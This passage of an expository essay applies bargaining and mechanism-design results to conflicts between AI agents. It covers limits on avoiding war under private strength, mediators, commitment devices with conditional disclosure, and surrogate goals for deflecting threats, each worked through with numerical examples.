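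### How general the problem is

Bester and Wärneryd (2006), in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that both sides are risk neutral, that their strengths are independent, that more strength always means a better chance of winning, and that war always destroys part of the prize. An agreement that never leads to war exists if and only if the fraction of the prize that survives a war is at most

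1 / (W₁ + W₂),

where W₁ and W₂ are the chances of winning that the strongest type on each side expects. In the example with q at 20%, each strong agent expects to win 82% of the time, so the limit is 1/1.64, or about 0.61. A war would have to destroy at least 39% of the market before the two sides could rule it out. With q at 80%, it would only have to destroy about 14%. If war destroys half the prize or more, an equal split is always acceptable.

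Unlike the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, this result doesn't require a continuous range of types, and it holds even though everybody knows that a peaceful settlement would save money. Bester and Wärneryd show that if permanent peace is possible at all, a fixed split that ignores the reports can achieve it, so a cleverer way of using the reports wouldn't help.

They also show that better information about the other side's strength makes peace easier if additional strength brings diminishing returns. War becomes harder to avoid as it becomes less destructive. If strength varies continuously, the probability of war under any agreement that both sides would accept approaches 100% as the destruction from war approaches zero. This is less alarming than it sounds, because such wars waste almost nothing.

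Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, compare hidden strength with hidden costs. They require that each side be able to reject a settlement after seeing it, taking into account whatever the offer reveals about the opponent. If only the costs of war are private, an arbitrator can always keep the peace by offering each side a share equal to its known chance of winning, which works for the same reason as Alice and Bob's lottery. But Fey and Ramsay prove that an agent with low war costs can do better than one with high costs only under procedures that sometimes end in war.

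If strength is private, the offer can't be based on a known chance of winning. Fey and Ramsay treat the cost of war as a fixed sum for each side, and find that some procedure can guarantee peace if and only if the two costs add up to at least W₁ + W₂ − 1 of the prize. With q at 20%, that is 64% of the market. This is higher than Bester and Wärneryd's 39% because each side bears a fixed cost whether it wins or loses, while in Bester and Wärneryd's model only the winner bears the loss. In both models, peace requires war to cost a strong agent about $320 on average.

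Some procedures can still lead to war when the condition is met. Fey and Ramsay discuss a game in which one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a rival whose strength it doesn't know. If all levels of strength within some range are equally likely, war must cost at least twice as much as their condition requires for this game to always end peacefully.

An outside subsidy could make up the difference here too, but it would be expensive. In the example with q at 20%, the outsider would have to add $312 to the $1,000 market to give each side $656. That subsidy would be more than the $200 the war would destroy.

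The ability to make binding commitments doesn't solve this problem, though it is the main reason to expect AI agents to do better than states. Bester and Wärneryd already assume that agents can bind themselves to whatever the agreement decides. The strong agent objects earlier, when it chooses whether to sign.

### Leaving some risk of war

If the agents can't rule out war, they can try to make it rare. They can keep some risk of war for agents that claim to be strong, which discourages weak agents from making that claim because they have more to fear from a war than strong agents do.

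With q at 20%, Bester and Wärneryd's formulas give this scheme. If both agents report that they are weak, they split the market equally. If both report that they are strong, they always fight. If one reports that it is strong and the other that it is weak, they fight about 63% of the time, and otherwise the one that reported strength gets $720 and the other $280. A weak agent then expects about $431 whether it tells the truth or lies, so it has no reason to lie. A strong agent expects $656, the same as it would get from refusing the scheme. The overall chance of war is 24%, compared with 36% for the coin toss, and no scheme that both sides would accept can lower it further.

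Such schemes can be hard to guess. Bester and Wärneryd give an example with four equally likely strength levels and a war that leaves 80% of the prize. Under the best scheme, an agent at the second-lowest level never fights the weakest type, always fights its equal, and fights the two stronger types 59% and 35% of the time. A program could easily calculate these numbers, but only if its designers knew how likely each strength level was.

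Someone also has to collect the reports, such as an arbitrator, who can enforce decisions, or a mediator, who can only make proposals that either side may reject. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares the two using the same model with two levels of strength, and finds that the mediator can prevent war just as often as the arbitrator.

For example, suppose q is 60%. An arbitrator does best by letting two strong agents fight about 69% of the time and making all other pairs settle, with a strong agent getting about $673 against a weak one. A mediator can't copy this, because a strong agent offered $673 could infer that its opponent is weak, and it would refuse because war against a weak opponent is worth $720. The mediator instead offers a strong agent facing a weak one $720 most of the time and $500 about 21% of the time, which still averages $673. Two strong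 agents who are allowed to settle also get $500 each, so a strong agent offered $500 can't tell which kind of opponent it has. It should put the chance of a weak one at about 31%, which makes war worth exactly $500 on average, so it gains nothing by refusing.

This only works if the mediator keeps the reports confidential. If the agents declare their strength directly to each other, a strong agent always knows when it is facing a weak one and holds out for $720. A weak agent then gains more by claiming to be strong, so strong pairs have to fight more often to discourage false claims.

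| Chance that each agent is strong | What a strong agent expects from war | Chance of war with a coin toss that either side can refuse | With direct talks | With a confidential mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $656 | 36% | 24% | 24% |
| 60% | $528 | 84% | 31% | 25% |
| 80% | $464 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The column for direct talks assumes one round of honest declarations, followed by a public random draw that decides whether the talks succeed. The zeros in the last row assume that each side expects the other to accept.

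The mediator must also be able to commit to walking away. When two agents have both truthfully reported that they are strong, an equal split would give each of them $500 and a war only $400, so a mediator who wants peace will be tempted to propose the split. But if weak agents expect this, they will all claim to be strong, and the scheme will fail. Hörner and colleagues find that an arbitrator who can't commit to walking away is useless in their model, because the agents wouldn't agree to take part, and that a mediator who can't may be no better than direct talks. This commitment might be easier for a program with readable code than for a human diplomat.

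They also assume that the mediator is impartial. A company that mediates between AI agents for a commission might not be, but Yamaguchi (2025), in *Essays in Economic Theory*, gives some reason for optimism. He models the sale of a good through an intermediary who wants a high price because they earn a percentage of it. The intermediary can neither commit to a price nor impose one. If the commission is small enough, the best achievable result is still better than when the seller makes the offer. His model is about sales, though, and doesn't include the option of going to war.

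The risk of war gives agents a reason to report their strength honestly, but agreements to soften conflict are meant to replace war with a surrogate outcome. If the agents have agreed that every failed negotiation will end in an equal split, a weak agent risks nothing by claiming to be strong.

However, the destruction caused by war adds little to the deterrent against bluffing. A weak agent that bluffs its way into a war with a strong one expects $80, while the settlement for two strong agents would have given it $500. If a harmless contest with the same odds replaced the war, the bluffer would expect $100, only $20 more. So a surrogate outcome can still discourage false claims if its result depends on the agents' actual strength.

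### What a simulated war would have to measure

Suppose the lottery used the agents' true strengths. With q at 20%, a strong agent would expect $820 from the lottery and $656 from war, while a weak agent would expect $420 from the lottery and $336 from war. Both types would sign, and they would never fight.

This is consistent with the impossibility results, which assume that payoffs after a peaceful settlement depend only on what the agents said or did in the negotiations. Under the measured lottery, payoffs depend on strength itself, so a weak agent can't get a strong agent's share by acting strong. Yamaguchi, in a chapter based on joint work with Takuro Yamashita, finds a similar contrast in markets where only the seller knows the quality of the goods. Under certain conditions, no exchange of unverifiable claims can get trade started, but trade becomes possible once hard evidence is available.

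Work on safe Pareto improvements has mostly left open where the measurements would come from. In the program games of DiGiovanni and colleagues, both players know all the payoffs, so neither can have hidden strength. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat as a historical precedent for safe Pareto improvements. Single combat measures the strength of the champions rather than the armies, so a king with a large army and a mediocre champion would have had good reason to decline.

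A simulation that relies on each side's own report of its resources is no better than the reported lottery. To improve on it, the simulation would have to directly measure what would decide the war, such as the agents' hardware, money, weapons and plans. AI agents may have an advantage here, because a simulator could run copies of them instead of relying on descriptions of their skill. But it would also need to check that each agent owns the resources it presents, since a weak agent could otherwise rent computing power for the day of the test.

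The measurement doesn't have to be very accurate, because the $200 saved by not fighting can make up for quite a lot of error. Suppose the test misjudges strong and weak agents equally often, a quarter of the time. With q at 20%, a strong agent would still expect $660 from the lottery, slightly more than from war.

Errors that an agent can predict are much more harmful. If a strong agent's advantage is a secret technique that the simulator doesn't model, the agent knows the test will class it as weak. It expects only $420 from the lottery, so it refuses to sign. If weak agents know a trick for looking strong, they will all use it, and the lottery becomes a coin toss again. A test with a few predictable errors could therefore do worse than a cruder test whose errors nobody can predict.

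Some parts of an agent's strength may be impossible to read from its code or equipment. Fearon's examples of states' private information include their population's willingness to endure a long war and what third parties intend to do. An AI agent's strength could similarly depend on whether its owner will keep paying for the fight or whether another company will help it.

The simulated agents would also have to show the same restraint as the real ones. Alice might hold back her most aggressive ads in a real war because they would damage her reputation. In a simulation they wouldn't hurt her reputation, so she would use them, and the simulation would overstate her chances. The simulation could penalize her for the damage, but setting the penalty would require knowing how much she cares about her reputation, which is private information she has a reason to understate.

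Even a perfect measurement of strength would prevent only the losses from fighting. Bester and Wärneryd's model starts after both sides have built up their strength. A lottery that rewards real strength gives agents an incentive to keep building it, and that incentive may be greater than before if agents gain more from the lottery than they did from war.

Finally, the agents have to show the simulator what they would fight with, including plans that may depend on secrecy. Japan's plan in 1904 was worth more while Russia didn't know about it. A simulator that announces only the winner reveals much less than an open inspection, but the agents would have to commit to accepting the result before the test begins. If one of them could back out afterwards, knowing the winner would help it decide whether to fight.

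## Proving private information on condition that the other side does too

The limits on honest bargaining described so far assume that agents cannot prove their claims. If Alice could prove how strong she is, a weak agent could no longer pass for a strong one, and Bob could base his offer on her actual strength. However, proof often reveals more than an agent wants to show, as an inspection of Japan's war plan would have done in 1904. Agents that can read each other's programs may be able to address this problem by disclosing private information only to an agent that has already committed to using it in an agreed way.

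### Why silence looks bad

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that could hold any number of apples from 0 to 100. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet about it, but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later and enforce a guarantee. Suppose the seller promises at least six apples. The buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box sold without a promise is empty. Buyers assume the lowest number the promise allows, so the seller does best to state the exact number.

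Private information can come out through a process economists call unravelling. In a conflict, the strongest type would prove its strength first, because it loses the most by being mistaken for an average agent. The next strongest type is then the strongest of those still silent, so it does the same, and so on down to the weakest. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) note that Milgrom reached the same result independently in 1981, and that it requires disclosure to cost nothing and the informed side to always have the information, and the other side to know this.

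Silence becomes ambiguous if the other side isn't sure that the silent party has the information. Suppose a box holds 10, 50 or 90 apples with equal probability, buyers pay $1 for each apple they expect to get, and half of all sellers have lost count. Sellers who know they have 50 or 90 apples disclose the number. Those who know they have 10 stay silent, because buyers can't distinguish them from sellers who have lost count. The average box from a silent seller holds 40 apples, so they collect $40. An AI agent that has never fought an advertising war could similarly claim not to know how good it would be at one.

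Proof also has to get the agent a better deal. If a buyer proves that an object is worth $80 to him, the seller may charge him $80. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this, in which one side can use what it learns to leave the other no better off than if it had walked away. In some equilibria, the agent who can prove its type is worse off than if proof had been impossible.

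### An inspection that reveals too much

DiGiovanni and Clifton show how unravelling can fail in a war over territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and they fight if country 2 rejects it. Country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong, but country 1 doesn't.

To put numbers on this, suppose a weak army would win 30% of the time and a strong one 60%, and war would cost each side as much as 10% of the territory is worth. A weak country 2 then accepts any offer of at least 20%, while a strong one holds out for 50%. If country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that the army is strong, it does best to offer 20% and risk a war. This gives it 70% of the territory's value on average, compared with 50% if it made an offer that both types would accept. In an earlier version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, give the general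 condition. Country 1 makes the low offer if the chance of a strong army is below

(p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c₁ + c₂),

where p_S and p_W are the chances that a strong and a weak army would win, and c₁ and c₂ are the two sides' costs of war. With these numbers, the threshold is 60%.

A strong country 2 could invite inspectors to confirm its strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose that if country 1 makes a sneak attack on the weak point, it gains the equivalent of 5% of the territory and country 2 loses 15%. If country 1 attacks the other place, it loses 10%. Country 1 won't attack without knowing which place is weak, because it would lose 2.5% on average. After an inspection, it would offer country 2 50% and then attack the weak point, leaving country 2 with 35%. Country 2 expects 50% from war, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

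Country 1 can't respond to this silence by assuming the worst, because there is no single worst type. A country with its weak point at the first location would like to pass for one with its weak point at the second, and vice versa. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a result by Hagenbach and colleagues that guarantees full disclosure if there is no such cycle of types that want to pass for one another.

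If the inspectors could certify the army's strength without seeing the weak point, a strong country 2 could safely let them in. With these numbers, though, it would gain nothing by doing so, because country 1 would offer exactly the 50% that country 2 already expected from war. Even a small inspection fee would deter country 2 from admitting them.

Whether partial proof works also depends on how the other side interprets what an agent leaves out. In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) give an example of a sender who wants to prove its high quality but hide an irrelevant trait. If the receiver draws no conclusions about the hidden trait, a high-quality sender gets a payoff of 1. In another equilibrium, the receiver treats any omission as evidence of one particular trait, which pressures every sender to reveal everything, and a high-quality sender gets −1. They argue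 that the first outcome is more plausible because all high-quality senders would gain by jointly announcing that they will prove their quality and nothing else.

Even complete freedom to choose what to prove doesn't always prevent war. In an appendix to the 2022 version, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a village whose warriors camp on a mountain, with stronger warriors camping higher up. Enemy paratroopers want to land near the camp, while the villagers want them to land far from their homes, which lie along two sides of the mountain. In equilibrium, villages with high camps disclose the location and settle, while those with low camps stay silent and fight. A camp close to one side can be far from the other, so the average location of the silent villages' camps is at least as far from the homes as any one of those camps, and staying silent steers the paratroopers away from the homes. In their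 numerical example, about 62% of villages stay silent, and in some of the resulting wars both sides would have preferred a settlement.

### Making disclosure part of the commitment

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a commitment game, in which players can make both their actions and their disclosures depend on what the other player has committed to. With two players, it works as follows:

1. Each player learns its own type.
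2. Without seeing the other's choice, each player submits a commitment device. The device contains a rule for whether to disclose the player's type and a rule for what to do. Both rules can depend on the other player's device.
3. Each device checks the other and discloses either its player's exact type or nothing.
4. Both players see a public random signal, which they can use to carry out a lottery if the agreement includes one.
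5. Each device acts, using the signal and whatever the other device has disclosed.

A device can withhold a type but can't present a false one.

In the war example, the countries could agree that country 2 gets 60% of the territory if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, with no attack on the weak point. Country 2's device lets the inspectors in only if country 1 has submitted the device that carries out this agreement. Otherwise it keeps them out and fights. Country 1's device makes the agreed offer if country 2 has submitted the matching device, and otherwise offers nothing. When country 2 is strong, it now gets 60% instead of the 50% it expected from war, and country 1 gets 40% instead of 30%.

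If each device waited for the other to disclose first, neither could decide whether to disclose. The devices avoid this deadlock by checking which device the other player has submitted, not what that device will do.

### The folk theorem

In game theory, a folk theorem describes all the payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium, and the set is usually large. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that in their commitment game, this set consists of every payoff that is feasible and interim individually rational.

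Write t for the two players' types and μ(t) for what the agreement prescribes when those are the types. A payoff is feasible if some such agreement produces it. If u_B is Bob's payoff in the underlying game, he expects

x_B(t_B) = E[u_B(t, μ(t))]

once he knows his own type, t_B, where the average is over Alice's possible types. This is interim individually rational for Bob if Alice has some punishment τ, which may depend on her own type, such that

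x_B(t_B) ≥ max over a of E[u_B(t, a, τ)]

for each of his types, where a is any action Bob could take. In other words, no type of Bob would rather face the punishment, provided he doesn't know Alice's type. The same must hold for Alice with the roles reversed.

To sustain such an agreement, each player submits a device that discloses the player's type and does the player's part of μ(t) if the other player has submitted the agreed device. Otherwise, it discloses nothing and carries out the punishment. If both players submit this device, each learns the other's type, so they have all the information they need to carry out the agreement.

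If Bob submits a different device, Alice's device keeps her type hidden and punishes him. Whatever his new device does, he acts without knowing her type, so he can expect at most the right-hand side of the inequality. That is no more than the agreement would have given him, so he has no reason to switch. The same argument applies to Alice, so the two devices are in equilibrium.

Every player's equilibrium payoff must be interim individually rational. Bob can always submit a device that commits to nothing, let Alice's device respond, and then take his best action. If his equilibrium payoff weren't interim individually rational, at least one of his types would gain by doing this.

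The proof does not require the agreement to be incentive compatible. A weak country 2 would prefer the 60% meant for a strong one, but it can't get it by lying, because the agreed device discloses its true type. If country 2 used a device that hid its type instead, country 1 would punish it.

### What happens to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that any type can make any report. The commitment game drops this assumption but can still satisfy all the theorem's other conditions, including the ban on outside money and each side's right to refuse after learning its own value.

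A buyer who has to prove his value can't understate it, so the mechanism no longer has to pay him an information rent. If both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the seller and the buyer can prove their values and trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's is higher. This achieves the full average gain of 1/6 without a subsidy, whereas the best rule based on unproven reports achieves 9/64. They have to commit to the midpoint price before disclosing anything, or the seller could charge whatever value the buyer had proved.

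In the $100 audit example, Alice and Bob fought even though the war cost them $60 each. If they can prove their costs, they each pay $50 for the audit instead and save $10.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's 2022 version has an example that is even closer to an advertising war. Two firms compete for a prize by spending money. The one that spends more wins, but both lose what they spent. Suppose the prize is worth between $0 and $1,000 to each firm, with every value equally likely, and each firm knows only its own value. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, even though both could prove it, and together they spend $333 on average. The winner values the prize at $667 on average, so the firms' spending uses up half of that value.

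With conditional disclosure, both firms can prove their values and let the one with the higher value win with a tiny bid. Their combined gain then rises from $333 to almost $667. Tossing a coin for the prize, with no spending, would give them $500. Before a firm knows its rival's value, it expects about twice as much from this agreement as from the contest, however little it values the prize. But the agreement isn't incentive compatible, because without proof the firm with the lower value would claim to have the higher one.

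### What commitment can achieve without conditional proof

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) had already proved a folk theorem for conditional commitments in two-player games without private information, similar to Tennenholtz's result for programs. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extended this to games where players have private information they can't prove. The equilibrium payoffs are then those that are feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible. So binding commitments don't get around the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem when players can't prove their private information. In the war example, the split of 60% and 30% would fail under Forges's assumptions, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong.

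Proof that goes to everyone can reveal a player's private information to others who don't intend to cooperate. In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2012) let players write contracts that refer to each other's text, and find that these contracts generally achieve less than a central mechanism designer could. Players of different types may write different contracts, so a player who reads the other's contract may learn its type.

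An example from Peters and Szentes's 2009 working paper shows how revealing private information in a contract can help a defector. A row player has one of two equally likely types, and a column player has no private information. Each gets 3 if they choose the right pair of actions for the row player's type. A mechanism designer can arrange this by asking the row player for its type, because the row player would get only 2 by lying. With contracts, the row player has to reveal its type in the text of its contract so that the column player can choose the right action. The column player can then write a contract that leaves it free to choose any action, read the row player's type, and get at least 19/6, or about 3.17, however the row player punishes it.

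If the row player could hide its type from anyone who hadn't committed to cooperate, a column player who hadn't committed would have to guess it. The row player could then choose its punishment so that the column player, whichever action it takes, gets 4 against one type and −1 against the other. The column player would average only 1.5, so it would rather cooperate and get 3.

This drawback doesn't always matter. Peters and Szentes prove that contracts can achieve everything a designer could if the players' types are independent and neither player's payoff depends on the other's type. Conflicts over hidden strength don't meet the second condition.

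| Result | Can players prove their types? | Payoffs they can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | There is no private information | Feasible and individually rational |
| Forges | No | Feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible |
| Peters and Szentes | No, but contracts can give types away to any reader | In general, fewer than a central designer could achieve |
| DiGiovanni and Clifton | Yes, and they can choose whom to show | Feasible and interim individually rational |

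### A program that checks before it discloses

Like Tennenholtz's program, the devices in the folk theorem cooperate only if the other program's text matches exactly. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a program that responds to what the other program would do, however it is written.

It builds on a program that Oesterheld designed for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. Two copies would simulate each other forever if ε were zero, but because ε is positive, one of the simulations eventually cooperates unconditionally. The simulation that started it copies that move, and so on up to the real decision, so the two programs always cooperate with each other.

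Private information makes this harder, because an agent may not know what the agreement requires of it until it knows the other's type. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program therefore makes two decisions, and each can involve simulating both of the other program's decisions. When Alice's program chooses an action, it normally does the following:

1. Simulate whether Bob's program would disclose his type. If it wouldn't, punish him.
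2. If it would, then with probability ε, do Alice's part of the agreement without further checks.
3. Otherwise, simulate what Bob's program would do. Do Alice's part if it would do his, and punish him if it wouldn't.

When it decides whether to disclose Alice's type, it follows similar steps:

1. With probability ε, disclose without any checks.
2. Otherwise, disclose only if Bob's program would also disclose and would act as the agreement requires. With more than two players, this includes punishing anyone who breaks the agreement.

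The programs share their random numbers, one for each level of simulation, so that copies of the program stop checking at the same level. The programs can't detect which level they are on. If they could, a dishonest program could cooperate when it was being simulated and defect when the decision was real.

A shortcut guarantees that the simulations end even if Bob submits a different program. If the random number for the next level is below ε, Alice's program checks only whether Bob's program would disclose immediately, and stops Bob's program if it tries to run another program first. Alice's program therefore occasionally punishes a program that would have cooperated.

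Unconditional cooperation also gives cheaters a small opening. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that nobody can gain more than

δ = u((1 − ε)^−2 − 1)

on average by submitting a different program, where u is the highest payoff that any player can get in the game. If u is 10 and ε is 0.01, δ is about 0.20. The term (1 − ε)² is the probability that neither of the first two levels cooperates unconditionally, which is about 98% here. In those cases, the program catches and punishes the cheater.

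A smaller ε leaves less to exploit but requires deeper simulations. Between two copies, the simulations generally end when the random number falls below ε on two levels in a row. With ε at 0.01, that takes about 10,000 levels on average, and each simulation can start two more. Raising ε to 0.1 would reduce the average to about 110 levels but raise δ to about 2.3. Even 110 levels of doubling is far too many simulations to run one by one, so a practical version would have to store and reuse results.

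### Proving what an agent runs and what it wants

All of this requires an agent to prove that the code it has shared is the code that will make its decisions. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this obstacle but don't solve it. They wrote in 2023 that no existing AI system was transparent enough for their scheme. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that agents' commitments may be incompatible.

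Hardware can provide part of the proof. Some processors can sign a digital fingerprint of the program they have loaded, and the other side can compare that fingerprint with the code it has read. But the owner might still be able to override the program's decision afterwards. And if the program is a neural network, the fingerprint identifies the network but doesn't reveal how the network will behave. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinated.

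Preferences may be even harder to prove. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. Bob's claim about how much he would mind losing the market is more like the doctor's. If his agent contains an explicit list of payoffs, Alice can read it, but she can't tell whether Bob wrote down his real preferences, and he may have a reason not to. A neural network may not contain such a list. Bob could show Alice the prompt he gave it, but in the experiment on surrogate goals described earlier, prompting a model to adopt a goal was a poor way to make it act on that goal.

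Grossman also considers sellers who can't prove their product's quality directly. They can offer a warranty against something buyers can easily observe, such as a car breaking down. The warranty costs more for sellers of bad cars. Similarly, an agent like Alice who can't prove that her advertising is effective might be able to agree to pay Bob if it misses a sales target in a trial. This would be easier to do for strength than for preferences, whose effects are less visible.

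Sharing code can also reveal too much. If Alice's costs are written into her program, Bob learns them as soon as he reads it, before his own program has disclosed anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from its private information, so that the agent can share the code without revealing the information. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves into a secure box. The copies inspect each other's full code and report only what the devices decided. If a copy tries to pass on anything that the other agent's device refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. The agents wouldn't need a mediator to decide for them, but both would have to trust the box.

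The box doesn't help with information that the agreement itself discloses. Country 1 can't forget where the weak point is once it knows, so its promise not to attack has to remain binding for as long as country 2 has the weak point, which may be long after the countries have divided the territory.

### Punishments and the choice of agreement

The folk theorem compares an agreement with the worst punishment the other side can commit to, which may be much worse than what would happen without an agreement. In the war example, country 1 expects 64% of the territory from the split of 60% and 30%, less than the 70% it expected from ordinary bargaining. It agrees only because country 2 has committed to fight if it doesn't, which would leave country 1 with 54%. Under that commitment, even a weak country 2 must reject offers it would otherwise accept.

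Celik and Peters (2014), in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, study what contracts can achieve without such threats. In their model, any disagreement cancels the contracts, and each player then does whatever is best for it. Under that assumption, the two countries would need different terms. For example, country 2 could get 55% of the territory if it proves it is strong and 20% otherwise. Country 1's expected share would then be 73%, and both types of country 2 would do at least as well as in ordinary bargaining. These terms still rely on proof, because without it a weak country 2 would claim the 55%.

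Celik and Peters also find that contract offers can reveal information that makes refusal less attractive, even without a threat. In their example, two firms are considering a cartel and don't know each other's production costs. If high and low costs are equally likely for both, a low-cost firm 1 expects a profit of 196 from competing when neither knows the other's costs. If firm 2's offer has revealed its costs, firm 1 expects only about 192 on average from refusing to join.

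Finally, the agents have to settle on the same agreement, and the theorem allows many. Country 1 and a strong country 2 would both prefer peace to war if country 2 got any share of the territory between 50% and 70%. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that agents would need to coordinate on a target beforehand or be flexible about which one they accept. If country 1's device is set for a strong country 2 to get 55% and country 2's device is set for 60%, the devices don't match. Country 2 then keeps the inspectors out, country 1 offers nothing, and they go to war over a difference of 5% of the territory.

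## Surrogate goals when the cost of a threat is private

When commitment devices have to match, both sides must coordinate on an agreement. A surrogate goal requires less, because Bob can adopt one alone, without Alice signing or reporting anything. Alice only has to prefer threatening to burn money over threatening to run ads. Her preference depends on what each threat would cost her, which she knows better than Bob does.

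### Two conditions that pull against each other

To work, a surrogate goal has to draw threats away from the original goal, and it should leave the threatener no better off than before. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* calls the second condition threatener-neutrality. A threatener-friendly surrogate goal makes threats more attractive, and a threatener-hostile one makes them less attractive.

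Baumann argues for a surrogate goal that is as neutral toward threateners as possible. A friendly one makes extortion more rewarding, so the target hands over more. A hostile one may provoke threateners to punish targets for adopting it. They would direct that punishment at the original goal, because that is all the target cares about while deciding whether to adopt the surrogate.

If Bob knew Alice's costs exactly, he could almost satisfy both conditions by making the surrogate threat a cent cheaper for her. She would switch and be only a cent better off. But suppose the $100 of ads would also bring Alice new customers worth $30, so the ads would cost her only $70 overall. She will keep threatening to run them unless Bob's agent treats burning $70 or less as an equal threat. If she instead expects the ads to cause her $30 of legal trouble, she already prefers burning $100, and letting her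 burn only $70 makes her threat $60 cheaper than it was. Bob doesn't know which Alice he faces, so he can't choose a discount that is large enough for the first without being too generous to the second.

Choosing the surrogate carefully makes this easier. In Baumann's example of the platinum sphere, better mining could make the sphere cheap to produce, and demand from other industries could use up the platinum. He therefore recommends a surrogate whose cost rises and falls with that of the original threat. Burning money matches the ads' dollar cost well, but it doesn't carry their legal risks or have the same effect on Alice's reputation.

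Alice might also threaten the original goal and the surrogate goal at once to increase the pressure. Baumann's remedy is a surrogate goal with no upper limit, so that she can raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger sphere instead of also threatening the original goal.

A threat's side effects are harder to copy. Baumann points out that a punch may knock out its victim and so prevent him from fighting back, which no harmless substitute would do. Similarly, negative ads drain the revenue Bob would need to answer them. If Alice values that, she has a further reason to prefer the ads.

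### A model of the trade-off

Baumann's 2019 model begins with a two-stage game. First the target decides whether to give in. If it does, it loses R and the threatener gains R. If it refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat. If the threatener carries it out, the target loses T, which is larger than R, and the threatener loses C. If the threatener backs down, both get 0.

If both sides know that C is positive, the threat is empty. Once Bob has refused, running the ads would only cost Alice money, so he can safely refuse. Baumann then replaces −C with θ, the threatener's payoff from carrying out the threat, which only she knows. It may be positive, for instance because a reputation for ruthlessness is worth more to her than the ads cost. She carries out the threat if θ is at least 0, so the target gives in if

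R < P(θ ≥ 0) · T.

This is the same comparison that Bob made earlier when he didn't know whether Alice was serious or bluffing.

A surrogate goal adds a second private value. θO is the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θS is her payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate. The target loses T in the first case and nothing in the second. Baumann assumes for now that the threatener fully believes in the surrogate goal, so she threatens it whenever θS is greater than θO. If p is the probability that she ends up carrying out her threat, the surrogate goal saves the target

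p · T · P(θS > θO)

on average. This is the harm from executed threats multiplied by the share of threats that move.

Against this, a threatener with a cheaper threat can hold out for a better deal. Baumann estimates the difference with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what they would get if talks failed. He values failure at −αT for the target and −αC for the threatener, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how credible the threat is. A payment of R then leaves the target αT − R better off than failure, and the threatener αC + R better off. The product of these gains is largest when

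R = α(T − C)/2.

Every dollar off the threatener's cost therefore raises the payment by α/2 dollars. If she switches to the surrogate, her cost falls by θS − θO. If she doesn't switch, the payment stays the same. The target's average bargaining loss is

α · E[(θS − θO)+]/2,

where the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. Baumann admits that one can debate what failure should be worth in this formula, but he is mainly interested in how the loss changes as the surrogate becomes more attractive.

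The loss resembles the information rent in a sale, because threateners who find burning money much cheaper than advertising keep the difference.

### How much friendliness is worth buying

In Baumann's example, θO and θS are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of θO is 0 and the mean of θS is µ, so µ measures how much more attractive the surrogate threat is on average. The difference θS − θO is then normal with mean µ and variance 2. The chance that the threatener targets the surrogate is Φ(µ/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and

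E[(θS − θO)+] = µΦ(µ/√2) + e^(−µ²/4)/√π.

Suppose one unit is worth $50, ads would cost Bob $300, Alice carries out 10% of her threats, and α is 0.5.

| µ | Chance that the surrogate is targeted | E[(θS − θO)+] | Harm avoided | Bargaining loss | Net gain for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | $15.00 | $7.05 | $7.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.85 | $19.14 | $10.61 | $8.53 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.20 | $22.81 | $15.00 | $7.81 |
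| 2 | 0.92 | 2.05 | $27.64 | $25.63 | $2.01 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 3.01 | $29.49 | $37.61 | −$8.12 |

Raising µ from 0 to 2 increases the chance of deflecting a threat from 0.50 to 0.92, but it also raises the expected gap from 0.56 to 2.05, and Bob's loss in bargaining grows in proportion to that gap. Each further increase in µ persuades fewer additional threateners to switch, while giving a bigger discount to everyone who would have switched anyway. Bob does best with µ at about 0.5, which makes the surrogate threat $25 cheaper on average and leaves more than a third of threats aimed at his business.

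This depends heavily on the stakes. If the ads would cost Bob $3,000 and everything else stayed the same, he would do best to make the surrogate about $140 cheaper, and would deflect almost 98% of threats. This fits Baumann's reason for proposing surrogate goals, which was to prevent extremely bad outcomes rather than to save money in everyday disputes.

Baumann warns that for some values of T, p and α, a surrogate goal may not be worthwhile at any level of friendliness. In his normal example, though, that can happen only if adopting the goal itself costs something. A surrogate so unattractive that few threateners choose it also gives those few very little extra bargaining power, so the target still gains slightly. At µ = −1, Bob deflects only 24% of threats but still gains $4.69 on average.

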